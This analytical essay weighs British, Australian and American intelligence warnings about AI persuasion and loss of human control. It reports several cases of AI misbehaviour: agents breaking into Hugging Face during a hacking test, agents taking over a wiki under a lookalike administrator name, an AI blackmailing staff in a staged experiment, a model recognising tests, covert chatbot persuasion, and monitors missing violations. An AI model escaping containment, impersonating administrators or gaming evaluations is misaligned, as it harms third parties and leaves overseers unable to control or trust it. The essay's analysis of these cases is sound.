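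The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. To help the human side, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for time to prepare and offered them prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to AI, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the model and saw what it would have written in their place.

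| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(The shifts are relative to the control group. The lead over coached debaters comes from a comparison within their own experiment.)

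The models won mainly because they wrote more. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. These findings are the most relevant to disinformation, because they suggest that lying would do little to weaken a campaign.

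In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 6.6 pence. But most of the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on giving about four and a half months later.

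These participants had agreed to a long political discussion and were paid for it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

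The eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a vote on a proposed payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the smaller shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the covert campaign may have had no effect on that question.

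The chatbot seldom found an opening. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to influence never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more opportunities. But too few openings can explain only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of receiving at least one argument from the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the campaign affected only the people who received one, the average effect on them was:

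0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is twice the overall effect but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The remaining difference probably arises because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. The passages about basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open discussion.

A company could instruct its chatbot to push harder, but users might notice. Even this restrained version made people more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok conspicuously inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company that retrained the model to persuade might persuade more effectively. They also point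 out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

Neither experiment tested the campaigns that agencies mostly describe, in which a foreign service spreads false stories through fake accounts or deepfakes. Such a service rarely owns a popular chatbot, so it first has to get strangers to start a conversation, and they can leave at any time. The experiments support Burgess's word "effective" for people who stay in the conversation, but they provide little evidence about how many people a hostile state could keep talking, or about the slower loss of trust that the Canadians predicted.

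### The British forecast of October 2023

The UK Government (2023) published its paper on generative AI on 25 October. Most of its forecasts ran to 2025, so readers can now compare them with events. Some of the firmest have held up. Officials thought AI progress was unlikely to slow, and it did not. They thought open-source models were highly unlikely to overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025, and in December 2025 AISI put the gap at four to eight months. They were almost certain that dependence on physical supply chains would still impede sophisticated terrorist attacks using AI. No public case contradicts this, but the absence of such attacks could equally mean that few terrorists tried.

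The more alarming passages are harder to check because their key phrases are not on the probability yardstick printed at the end of the paper. Officials wrote that generative AI "has the potential to" enhance terrorist propaganda, recruitment and weapons development, that it "can be used to" assemble knowledge for attacks, and that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026. They used "almost certainly" for the obstacle facing terrorists but did not say how likely AI was to help them, which a minister most needed to know.

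Officials made a bolder forecast that by 2025 risks to political systems and societies would become as significant as digital risks such as hacking and fraud. This looks too high. By the end of that year, an espionage campaign run largely by AI had been publicly reported, but there was no comparable evidence that AI had changed a country's politics. The paper gave no measure of significance, however, so the officials could reasonably disagree.

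### Which warnings have the firmest support

The warning best supported by public evidence is that AI can change people's minds in an open conversation. Two teams found large effects in randomised experiments with different participants and topics. But the best test so far of covert manipulation of whole electorates found an effect close to zero.

There is also good evidence that models improve novices' written knowledge of dangerous laboratory work, but the randomised trial in a real laboratory found at most a modest benefit. The claim that AI is speeding up radicalisation has the weakest support, because it rests on officials' impressions of cases that outsiders cannot examine. ASIO and the police may well be right, since they see the suspects' phones.

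Ministers also have to consider how much harm each danger could do. A government can expose and answer a propaganda campaign, but one successful biological attack could kill a great many people before anyone identified the cause. The laboratory trials are therefore worth repeating with current models and with people who already have some training, even though the 2025 result was fairly reassuring.

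## Warnings that AI may escape human control

Since October 2025, the heads of MI5 and MI6 have also warned publicly about AI systems that people may become unable to oversee or stop. An agency can uncover the plans of hackers, thieves and terrorists, but if people lose control of an AI system, there may be no plan to uncover and nobody to watch.

Analysts usually judge a threat by what an opponent can do and what it wants to do. For loss of control, the question of intent has no clear answer, because an AI system could do great damage while pursuing a harmless goal in a way nobody foresaw. The idea long predates the agencies' interest in it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed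 people at all such work "could design even better machines". He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

In Britain, ministers brought the idea that AI may escape human control into security policy before the heads of agencies spoke about it. The 2023 Bletchley declaration mostly said that its signatories urgently needed to understand such risks better. In his 2025 letter to Parliament, Kyle tied the risks to security by noting that AI was going into "the critical infrastructure that keeps our nation secure". If an AI system shut down part of the electricity grid, MI5 would have to care about the consequences even if no foreign state had ordered the shutdown.

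The government also commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. RAND's July 2025 report recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, according to the House of Lords Library.

### MI5, October 2025

McCallum raised the subject three months later, in his threat update of 16 October 2025. He said MI5 needed to "scope out the next frontier", which he described as "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". The words "potential", "future" and "may" weaken the claim. He then said he would choose his words carefully "given the risk of hype and scaremongering", was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and was on the whole a "tech optimist".

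He gave no example, probability or date, and described no activity beyond thinking about the problem. He said people would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be considering "what defending the realm might need to look like in the years ahead". AI might never intend any harm, he said, but it would be "reckless" to disregard the damage it could do.

This matched scientific opinion at the time. The House of Lords Library reported in its briefing for a January 2026 debate that experts agreed existing systems could not undermine human control, although some had begun to show rudimentary forms of the abilities required. McCallum's warning was repeated more widely than his disclaimers. The peer who asked the question for that debate quoted his words about evading control but not those about Hollywood. In an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, another peer quoted the same words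 alongside the AI Security Institute's worst case, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

### The AI Security Institute, November 2026

Thirteen months after McCallum spoke, the institute's directors explained how people might lose control of AI. Their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was dated 29 November, and No 10 published it the next day. The Straits Times reported that they wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes their warning that AI systems could take over more and more of the development work, which would speed up while people became less able to monitor the systems.

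The directors hedged their main judgement heavily. They thought that AI "could" outrun human oversight "on the current course", but said they were "highly uncertain" about this and described the consequences only as "potentially significant". "Could" gives no probability. The judgement also applies only to the current course, so the directors would not be wrong if governments or companies changed course and AI stayed under human oversight.

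They were much blunter about the present, writing that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". The difference in confidence is reasonable, since people who test models know more about what current methods can do than about how next year's models will behave.

On the same day, the AI Security Institute published *Technical primer*, an explanation of the subject for general readers. It defines recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI development, "whereby no human intervention is needed". The institute's staff wrote that people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and that there were reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

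### MI6, December 2026

Ministers were already dropping some of the hedges when they passed the letter on. The Prime Minister's Office reported Burnham's view that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI develops with little or no human involvement. In the statement further down the same page, Burnham said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

Metreweli spoke in Doha on 5 December, in her second set of public remarks as chief, according to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) quotes her most important sentence, which begins "With imminent recursive self-improvement" and calls for mechanisms to ensure that AI capabilities "don't surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them". She mentioned in passing that self-improvement was imminent, without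 hedging or arguing for it, as if her listeners already accepted it.

Metreweli was more careful elsewhere. The risks she called "potentially catastrophic" came from rogue actors who might use AI to build weapons or attack infrastructure. She said of the autonomous tools spreading at a time of international tension that "we may face unprecedented danger".

| | McCallum, October 2025 | The institute's directors, November 2026 | Metreweli, December 2026 |
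|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | "The years ahead" | Self-improvement "a lot closer" | Self-improvement "imminent" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may" evade control | Capabilities "could" outrun control | Mechanisms must prevent it |
| Stated doubt | Not a forecast of film scenarios | "Highly uncertain" | None about the timing |

The expected timing moved much closer, from years away to "imminent", but the claim about loss of control became only slightly stronger. Metreweli did not say that AI would escape, only that somebody had to make sure it didn't. She also used "imminent" to describe self-improvement, which is one way AI might come to evade control, whereas McCallum warned of the evasion itself.

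AI had changed a great deal between October 2025 and November 2026, so a stronger warning was reasonable. But it can't have changed nearly as much in the six days between the letter and the speech. MI6 may have had secret evidence that the institute lacked, but it takes fewer assumptions to suppose that the speaker left out a qualification that two officials had kept in their letter to the prime minister.

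### The argument behind the warnings

McCallum and Metreweli gave conclusions with little reasoning. The institute's directors gave reasons, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems are doing a growing share of the work of developing AI.
2. As a result, capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to oversee them.
3. AI systems sometimes act against their instructions.
4. Nobody has shown that current safeguards will work on more capable systems.

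If all four are true, people could lose control of advanced AI on the current course. Evidence from 2026 bears on each of them.

### How much of the research AI does

According to Faisal, Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic had already said in May that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software, though writing most of the code is evidently different from leading the research.

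At 26 per cent, people are still in charge of most of the work, but this could change suddenly. A research project, like the 32-step practice attack, is a long chain of tasks, so a small gain in reliability at each one can greatly raise the chance that AI finishes without help. Full automation would still require AI to have every skill the work involves.

The one outside estimate of how all this affects the pace of progress comes from METR, which Anthropic commissioned to measure it. METR published the result in November, and Salvaggio summarises it. Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they would previously have in two. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". On a simple reading, AI supplied about 0.8 of the extra year's progress.

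Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The company was also about to sell shares to the public. The blogger invertedpassion (2026) raises both points in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* but still concludes that a "crude form" of recursive self-improvement is already happening. That may be right, but doubling the speed of research is far short of doing it without human researchers.

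### Whether oversight can keep pace

Faster research can defeat oversight if building a model takes less and less time while testing one takes about as long as before. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory needs 12 months to build a generation of models, and that each generation cuts the time needed to build the next by a fifth. The building times are then 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 and 3.9 months. If testers always need four months, the sixth generation will be ready before they have finished testing the fifth.

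Mathematically, an unlimited number of generations would fit into 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. No real laboratory could do this, because it takes time to obtain chips and electricity and to complete training runs. If each generation is harder to improve than the last, AI's help may only keep the pace steady. Nobody knows which effect will be larger. This is presumably why the institute's staff wrote that progress might slow down.

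AI can also speed up the testing. The institute is studying the use of AI monitors to flag suspicious behaviour for people to audit. Its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Faisal reports it, suggests that such monitors still miss a good deal. When the model reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them. That rose to 51 per cent when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Perhaps the written reasoning made bad conduct look justified.

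If two reviewers each miss 19 per cent and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would miss only 0.19², or about 4 per cent. Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so adding a second copy would reduce the misses by much less.

The same evaluation found that the model suspected it was being examined in 85 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently afterwards, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Testers also need access to the model. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

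### The break-in of July 2026

Evidence that AI systems can act against instructions used to come mostly from staged experiments, such as the one in which an AI system blackmailed officials at a fictional company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, when they were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking skills. No criminal or hostile state had sent them.

According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), agents had evaded containment in three major incidents by early September. One was the AI Security Institute's accident with Mythos 5. In another, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. From 26 May they made some edits under a name that looked identical to the administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before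 it became public. After the Hugging Face attack, a UK Parliament committee asked the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents.

Moody objects to calling the agents "rogue" because the word suggests a personality in revolt and obscures the practical questions. The objection is fair, since the agents on the wiki were working together to solve tasks, and this can be explained without a desire for freedom. But the barriers still failed, and the intruders' lack of malice did not make the intrusion any less serious for Hugging Face.

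The break-in was a failure of containment but not a full loss of control, which would mean that people could not stop the agents even after noticing them. It does show that, outside a staged experiment, agents can do serious things their developers never asked for.

### Safeguards that nobody has proved

The AI Security Institute works on two kinds of safeguard, according to the House of Lords Library. Control methods, such as monitors that flag behaviour for people to audit, are meant to stop an AI system from undermining human control. Alignment methods are meant to make the system do what people intend, by rewarding the behaviour they want.

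Both kinds usually depend on people at some point, so their success with today's models is weak evidence that they will work on much more capable ones. An auditor has to understand what the system did, and a trainer has to recognise good behaviour to reward it. The Library notes that one of the main difficulties is developing alignment methods that need little or no human oversight.

Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who have written with leading staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, said companies' internal safeguards often "have not been deployed". Recursive self-improvement would begin inside a company, with unreleased models, so protections added at release would come too late.

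The safeguards may still work. The directors wrote that reliable evidence was missing, and a method can work before anyone has proved that it does. The evidence supports the directors' word, "could", but it does not support "imminent" under the institute's definition of recursive self-improvement. Five days before Metreweli spoke, the institute's staff wrote that people still chose the research priorities and that it was uncertain how far automation would go.

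### Doubts about the danger

Experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems might actively escape human control. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where specialists differed over how far companies could automate AI research. Opinion is more uniform among people who build the systems. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter arguing, among other things, that full automation of AI research was close. IFP, an American think tank, examined the claim and found empirical support for rapid progress.

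The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reported from interviews that chief executives at the leading companies regularly discuss recursive self-improvement, while academics discuss it less and doubt it more. One explanation interviewees gave is that researchers who believe in the technology leave universities to work on it. If so, the 1,300 signatures are weaker evidence than they look, because many signatories believed something similar before they were hired. However, the researchers who left have also seen unreleased models that academics have not.

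Salib (2026) raises a more unusual doubt in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that an AI system able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own successors, because it could not be sure they would share its goals. People face the same problem now in building AI stronger than themselves. A sufficiently cautious system might therefore decline to improve itself. But the argument applies to a system that is free to choose. At present, companies decide to build the next model and assign AI to the work, and an agent that fixes training code can help produce a successor without wanting one.

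Critics also complain, with more justification, that the danger is badly defined. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell true self-improvement from routine AI development, since programmers have long used software to write better software. Metreweli did not say whether any help from AI counts or whether the term requires a laboratory that runs without human decisions. Under the first definition, recursive self-improvement had already arrived by December 2026, so it was not imminent. Under the second, nobody has publicly shown that it is close.

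A minister could reasonably ask MI6 for a warning specific enough to be proved wrong. An invented example is "It is likely that by the end of 2027 a company will train a frontier model without any person choosing the experiments." An analyst might well refuse to sign that, and the refusal would give the minister some indication of how confident the agency is.

People who call the danger remote and people who call it urgent may disagree less than they seem to. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10 per cent, AJ Bell reported. This is one person's estimate, with no past cases to base it on. On the British probability yardstick, a chance of 10 to 20 per cent is "highly unlikely", so a minister might put aside a paper that used those words but be alarmed by one that gave the number.

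### The CIA director's reply

John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, responded to Metreweli the same day at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. He used President Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and talked about its potential for disease research and for food and water security, according to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?*. He said that AI was "like any technology" and that people should make sure it was "being properly directed for the right things".

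Much of this is compatible with what the British said. Metreweli spoke of AI's "incredible life-enhancing potential", and McCallum had called himself an optimist. In the reported remarks, Ratcliffe did not dispute that self-improvement was near, and he too wanted people to direct the technology. The disagreement is over whether AI is "like any technology". A car or a reactor does what its operators direct, or fails in ways that engineers can study. The British worry that a sufficiently capable AI system might not follow human direction, and saying that people should direct it properly assumes that they can.

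Ratcliffe's tone is also slight evidence that the agencies have no alarming secret reports on AI self-improvement. Britain and the United States share a great deal of intelligence, so if MI6 had such reports, the CIA would probably have seen some of them, and a director who had read them might sound more worried. But Ratcliffe was speaking in public and works for a president with strong views on AI, so a few sentences from him can't support a firm conclusion.

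### What a secret service can know

Metreweli said that MI6 was "with the labs" and had an "unusual and privileged view" of AI's promise and peril. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that the leading companies had been saying publicly for months that AI would soon be able to improve itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among those who issued the warning in September, according to OECD's *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026). If MI6 learned that self-improvement was imminent by talking to the companies, its chief was adding her authority to their opinion, and a minister who had heard both should not count them as two sources.

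Secret intelligence can add little to what developers and outside evaluators can learn about how American and British models behave. The developers run the models every day, and their engineers see more than an MI6 officer visiting the laboratory does. The AI Security Institute and METR can also examine at least some of the models.

Some countries, however, do not welcome outside testers. A Chinese developer might automate most of its research, or have an accident like the one in July, and tell nobody abroad. Discovering such things is ordinary work for a foreign intelligence service, and it matters because, as Metreweli said, a model released anywhere "can pose a risk everywhere". Agencies might also learn that somebody had stolen a model and was running it without safeguards. When an intrusion begins, GCHQ may be able to help establish whether it comes from a hostile state or from a company's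 AI agents that have escaped a test.

Agencies can also report on what other governments intend. Any international limit on self-improving AI would depend on whether rivals meant to keep to it, and a rival planning to cheat would have good reason to hide it. Metreweli mentioned "quiet channels" to adversaries who are "often just as concerned by the extraordinary changes in our world", but she did not say they were concerned about AI in particular. If they are, knowing so would be more useful to Burnham than another opinion about the timing, and hardly anyone else in his government could tell him.

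Intelligence analysts sometimes distinguish secrets, which somebody knows and is hiding, from mysteries, which nobody knows yet. An example of a secret is how far a Chinese laboratory has automated its research. Whether the next generation of models will accept correction is a mystery, so even an agent inside the world's best laboratory could report only that the researchers there were unsure.

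## Why agencies warn, and how far their interests colour the advice

Agency heads warn about AI even on questions where they have few secrets to report, such as whether future systems will accept human control. Some of their possible reasons serve the public and others serve the agency. An agency's motives are a good reason to check its warning, but a warning that suits the agency can still be true. An E-International Relations essay on intelligence failure recounts that the CIA cited the threat from Osama bin Laden when it sought more money before the attacks of 11 September 2001. That threat was real.

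### What evidence would reveal each motive

Outsiders can't observe motives directly, but different motives should lead agencies to behave differently.

| Motive | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Legal or professional duty | The agency gives warnings that ministers dislike, and withdraws those that prove wrong |
| Prompting businesses to defend themselves | The warning includes practical steps, and comes while there is time to take them |
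| Signalling to adversaries | The warning contains details that mainly the adversary would recognise |
| Avoiding blame for a missed threat | Warnings are vague, cover every possibility and multiply after a failure |
| Winning money or powers | Warnings cluster before budgets and bills, and the remedy is a bigger role for the agency |
| Securing a role in AI policy | The agency claims a subject that another body already covers |

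Australian law makes ASIO responsible for advising ministers on security, so warning them is part of its job. In a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) distinguishes the warning mission from ordinary analysis, in which analysts look for the most likely outcome. Part of that mission is to warn people with the authority to act, and to do so "purposely and persuasively". Officers who follow this doctrine will press ministers to take improbable dangers seriously, and outsiders may find this hard to distinguish from self-promotion.

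Private companies own much of what hackers attack, so agencies have to persuade managers as well as ministers. The Five Eyes statement of June 2026 fits this motive, because companies could follow most of its advice immediately. Such warnings are hard to judge afterwards. The political scientist Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), cites Avi Shlaim's point that if analysts predict a war and the attacker cancels it because surprise is lost, their success looks like a false prediction. If enough companies install their updates, the predicted surge in attacks may never come, and the agencies will seem to have exaggerated.

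Signalling to adversaries could help explain the September advisory on distillation, which revealed to six Chinese companies a good deal about what the American agencies had seen. It is a much weaker explanation for the warnings about loss of control, because they involve no enemy to deter.

There is little public evidence that agencies warn about AI to win funding. When Metreweli urged developers to open their laboratories to testing, she was recommending work done by the AI Security Institute rather than MI6. But agencies negotiate their budgets in private, so the lack of a public request for money is only weak evidence against that motive. Their wish for a role in AI policy is easier to see. When McCallum and Metreweli spoke about AI escaping human control, both were claiming a place for their agencies in a field where other experts were already advising the prime minister, though the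 agencies may well have something to contribute.

### Why over-warning can be rational

Betts argues that some intelligence failures are inevitable, because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. People also notice failures more than successes, since a prevented attack leaves little to see. An agency head can therefore expect more blame for an attack that nobody predicted than for predicting one that never happened.

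Suppose, purely for illustration, that a missed threat costs an agency 20 times as much as a false alarm. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit, and let *p* be the probability that the threat is real. If the agency warns, its expected cost is 1 − *p*, the chance of a false alarm. If it stays silent, its expected cost is 20*p*. Warning is cheaper when:

20*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/21, which is about 5 per cent.

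That is a "remote chance" on the British yardstick. If an agency faced 100 separate threats, each with a 10 per cent probability, warning about all of them would produce about 90 false alarms and 90 units of harm. Staying silent would mean about ten missed threats and 200 units of harm. The agency would do better to warn, although about nine in ten of its warnings would prove false.

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of an adviser. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 and, every year, denied his colleagues' predictions of war. He said he was "only wrong twice". He missed both world wars, but his success rate was still over 95 per cent.

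Whether an agency warns too often depends on whose losses are counted. A false alarm may slightly embarrass the agency but cost businesses a fortune. If a missed threat is only four times as bad for the public as a false alarm, warnings benefit the public only when the threat's probability is above 20 per cent. An agency that warns at 5 per cent is then protecting itself to the public's detriment whenever the probability is between 5 and 20 per cent. For an engineered epidemic, however, a missed threat could be far more than 20 times as bad for the public as a false alarm, and an agency that waited for a 5 per cent probability would warn too late.

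*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, a meteorology paper by Roulston and Smith (2004), uses a slightly different rule. Running to the flock costs its villagers the same amount whether or not there is a wolf, so they should respond when the probability of a wolf exceeds that cost divided by the loss they would avoid. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 21. The difference is tiny, but the paper's rule is more realistic for a company, which has to pay for new security even when the threat is real.

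### The cost of lost credibility

False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. If this lost credibility adds two units to the harm each false alarm does to the agency, the total is 3, and the threshold for warning rises to 3 ÷ (20 + 3), or about 13 per cent.

Roulston and Smith go further and assume that people stop listening when warnings often prove false. In their simplest case, the probabilities of the threats are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, responding costs almost nothing, and the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold, *t*. The amount of loss that warnings prevent is then proportional to:

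*t* × (1 − *t*²) ÷ 2

The first factor is the share of people who respond, and the rest measures the danger covered by the warnings. The product is greatest when the threshold *t* is 1/√3, or about 58 per cent. With a threshold of 5 per cent, warnings would prevent only about an eighth as much loss, because hardly anyone would respond.

The argument for a higher warning threshold suits everyday weather better than rare disasters. When Roulston and Smith assumed that confident forecasts were rare and the public was very impatient with false alarms, raising the threshold reduced total costs by less than 5 per cent. Warnings about catastrophic AI are closer to these conditions, so an agency can't protect itself simply by waiting until it is surer.

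Lost credibility can do great harm. In May 1973 Israel's military command thought an attack more likely than it did that October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. Betts writes that David Elazar, the chief of staff, had been wrong in May, so he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers in October, when he was right.

The damage is partly avoidable. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing drawing on studies of hazards such as bushfires, says that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. An intelligence agency may be unable to explain a false alarm without exposing a source. It can more easily follow Roulston and Smith's main recommendation, which is to state the probability and let each user decide whether to act. That also keeps the agency in the role of informing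 ministers, who can weigh the consequences for the public rather than for the agency.

### One speech for many audiences

ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, has several motives for what he says in his annual threat assessment. Before he began the series in 2020, ASIO's leaders rarely spoke outside closed briefings. The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO's Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) identifies the audiences for his June 2026 speech. He told a foreign intelligence service that ASIO had caught its officer, and said he was confirming this publicly in case the service had not told its own government. He also warned private investigators and lawyers that ignorance would not excuse work for a foreign state, asked journalists to consider how they reported the news, and advertised jobs at ASIO.

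After the attack on Jews at Bondi in December 2025, politicians and commentators questioned how much of its resources ASIO devoted to terrorism. Burgess replied that the agency had to counter several threats at once, and asked whether it should drop more than 40 priority counter-terrorism cases or ignore foreign sabotage. His reply may well have been a fair description of the work, a defence against blame and an argument for more staff.

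A message meant for one audience can have unwanted effects on another. In his 2024 speech, Burgess exposed a foreign spy team, partly to spread suspicion inside its service. He also said that an unnamed former Australian politician had "sold out their country". International Intrigue's *Australia's spooks just dropped an explosive annual 'Threat Assessment'* reports that, as a result, people in Australia circulated a long list of possible culprits and life became harder for many Chinese-Australians.

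A public speech might mention AI to alert businesses or impress recruits, as Burgess's 2025 forecast about espionage may have done, so the prominence of a warning there is weak evidence of how the threat ranks in secret advice. Ministers get separate briefings. The Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2024 Independent Intelligence Review* (2025), by Heather Smith and Richard Maude, recommended that the heads of ASIO and the national assessment office also brief the full cabinet once or twice a year. Comparing those briefings with the speeches would show how much ASIO adjusts its message for the public.

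### Testing for threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) developed four tests for it from the American debate over invading Iraq. He looked for claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, a pattern of worst-case claims on unrelated questions, double standards for evidence, and circular reasoning. He blamed political leaders more than the agencies for the exaggerations about Iraq.

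The AI warnings do fairly well on the first two tests. McCallum's 2025 remarks were well within the range of expert opinion. Metreweli's "imminent" is nearer the edge of that range, although many people who build frontier AI, and so have a stake in it, would agree with her. The NCSC's forecasts have tended to underestimate what AI would soon do, which counts against a pattern of worst-case forecasting.

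One could test for double standards by comparing how an agency treats a company's claims that its model is dangerous and that its safeguards work. An agency that accepts the first claim but demands proof of the second is favouring alarm. Little of this reasoning reaches the public. Testers particularly risk circular reasoning when they suspect a model of recognising tests. If the model misbehaves, that is evidence of danger, but if it behaves well, somebody may say it was hiding its intentions, so no result could count as reassuring. Testers can avoid this by looking for separate evidence that the model recognised the test, as the AI Security Institute did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

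The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter from an American think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, describes how a speaker can exaggerate without lying by mentioning a frightening possibility and leaving out its probability. An example is warning beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches. By this standard, many official statements about what AI "could" do are suspect. But the chapter concedes that prudent warning and threat inflation are hard to tell apart when the speaker's job is to warn.

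The chapter also offers a theory of which threats governments exaggerate. When a policy benefits a few organisations at the expense of all taxpayers, those organisations have reason to promote the threat, and hardly anyone has reason to pay for a rebuttal. If the cost falls on a few powerful organisations instead, they fight back. The theory suggests more caution about warnings of Chinese copying than about warnings of loss of control, because measures against copying help both the agencies and the American developers. Warnings about loss of control could lead to limits on those developers, who have the money and expertise to challenge the warnings.

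### When policy shapes intelligence

The political scientist Joshua Rovner defines *politicisation* as the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences. In FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), he distinguishes direct pressure, such as bullying analysts, from indirect pressure, such as asking the same question until the answer changes. Intelligence officials can also politicise their own work by letting their policy views affect their findings.

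Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argues that leaders apply such pressure for two reasons, according to a summary in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*. Presidents need intelligence to win public support for their policies. They also need to feel at ease with their decisions, which is easier if one policy seems better than the others in every respect. Analysts who report doubts make it harder for presidents to win that support and to feel at ease.

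Rovner's account of Iraq shows how pressure changed the text of assessments. In October 2002 American analysts raised their upper estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons from 100 tons to 500. They had no new information and took the figure from the size of the stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War. The CIA then removed phrases such as "we judge" from the public version. A press officer in the British prime minister's office suggested issuing the government's dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee because that "makes it more interesting to the media".

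Something similar could happen with AI, in either direction. A government that wants international limits on AI can use frightening assessments to support its case, and one that wants rapid growth can use calm ones. In December 2026 the heads of MI6 and the CIA each spoke broadly in line with their own government's policy. They may have adjusted their remarks to please their superiors, or the governments may have based their policies on the agencies' advice or appointed people who already shared their outlook. The speeches alone can't settle which explanation is right, but earlier drafts of the underlying assessments might, particularly if caveats were removed without any new evidence.

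Accusations of politicisation also need checking. Jervis suspects that people's side in the policy debate often determines whether they think a leader was asking proper questions or demanding a different answer. In a review of Betts's later work, The American Interest (2007) repeats a remark by Mark Lowenthal, a former intelligence official, that those who complain are sometimes just "losers in bureaucratic battles".

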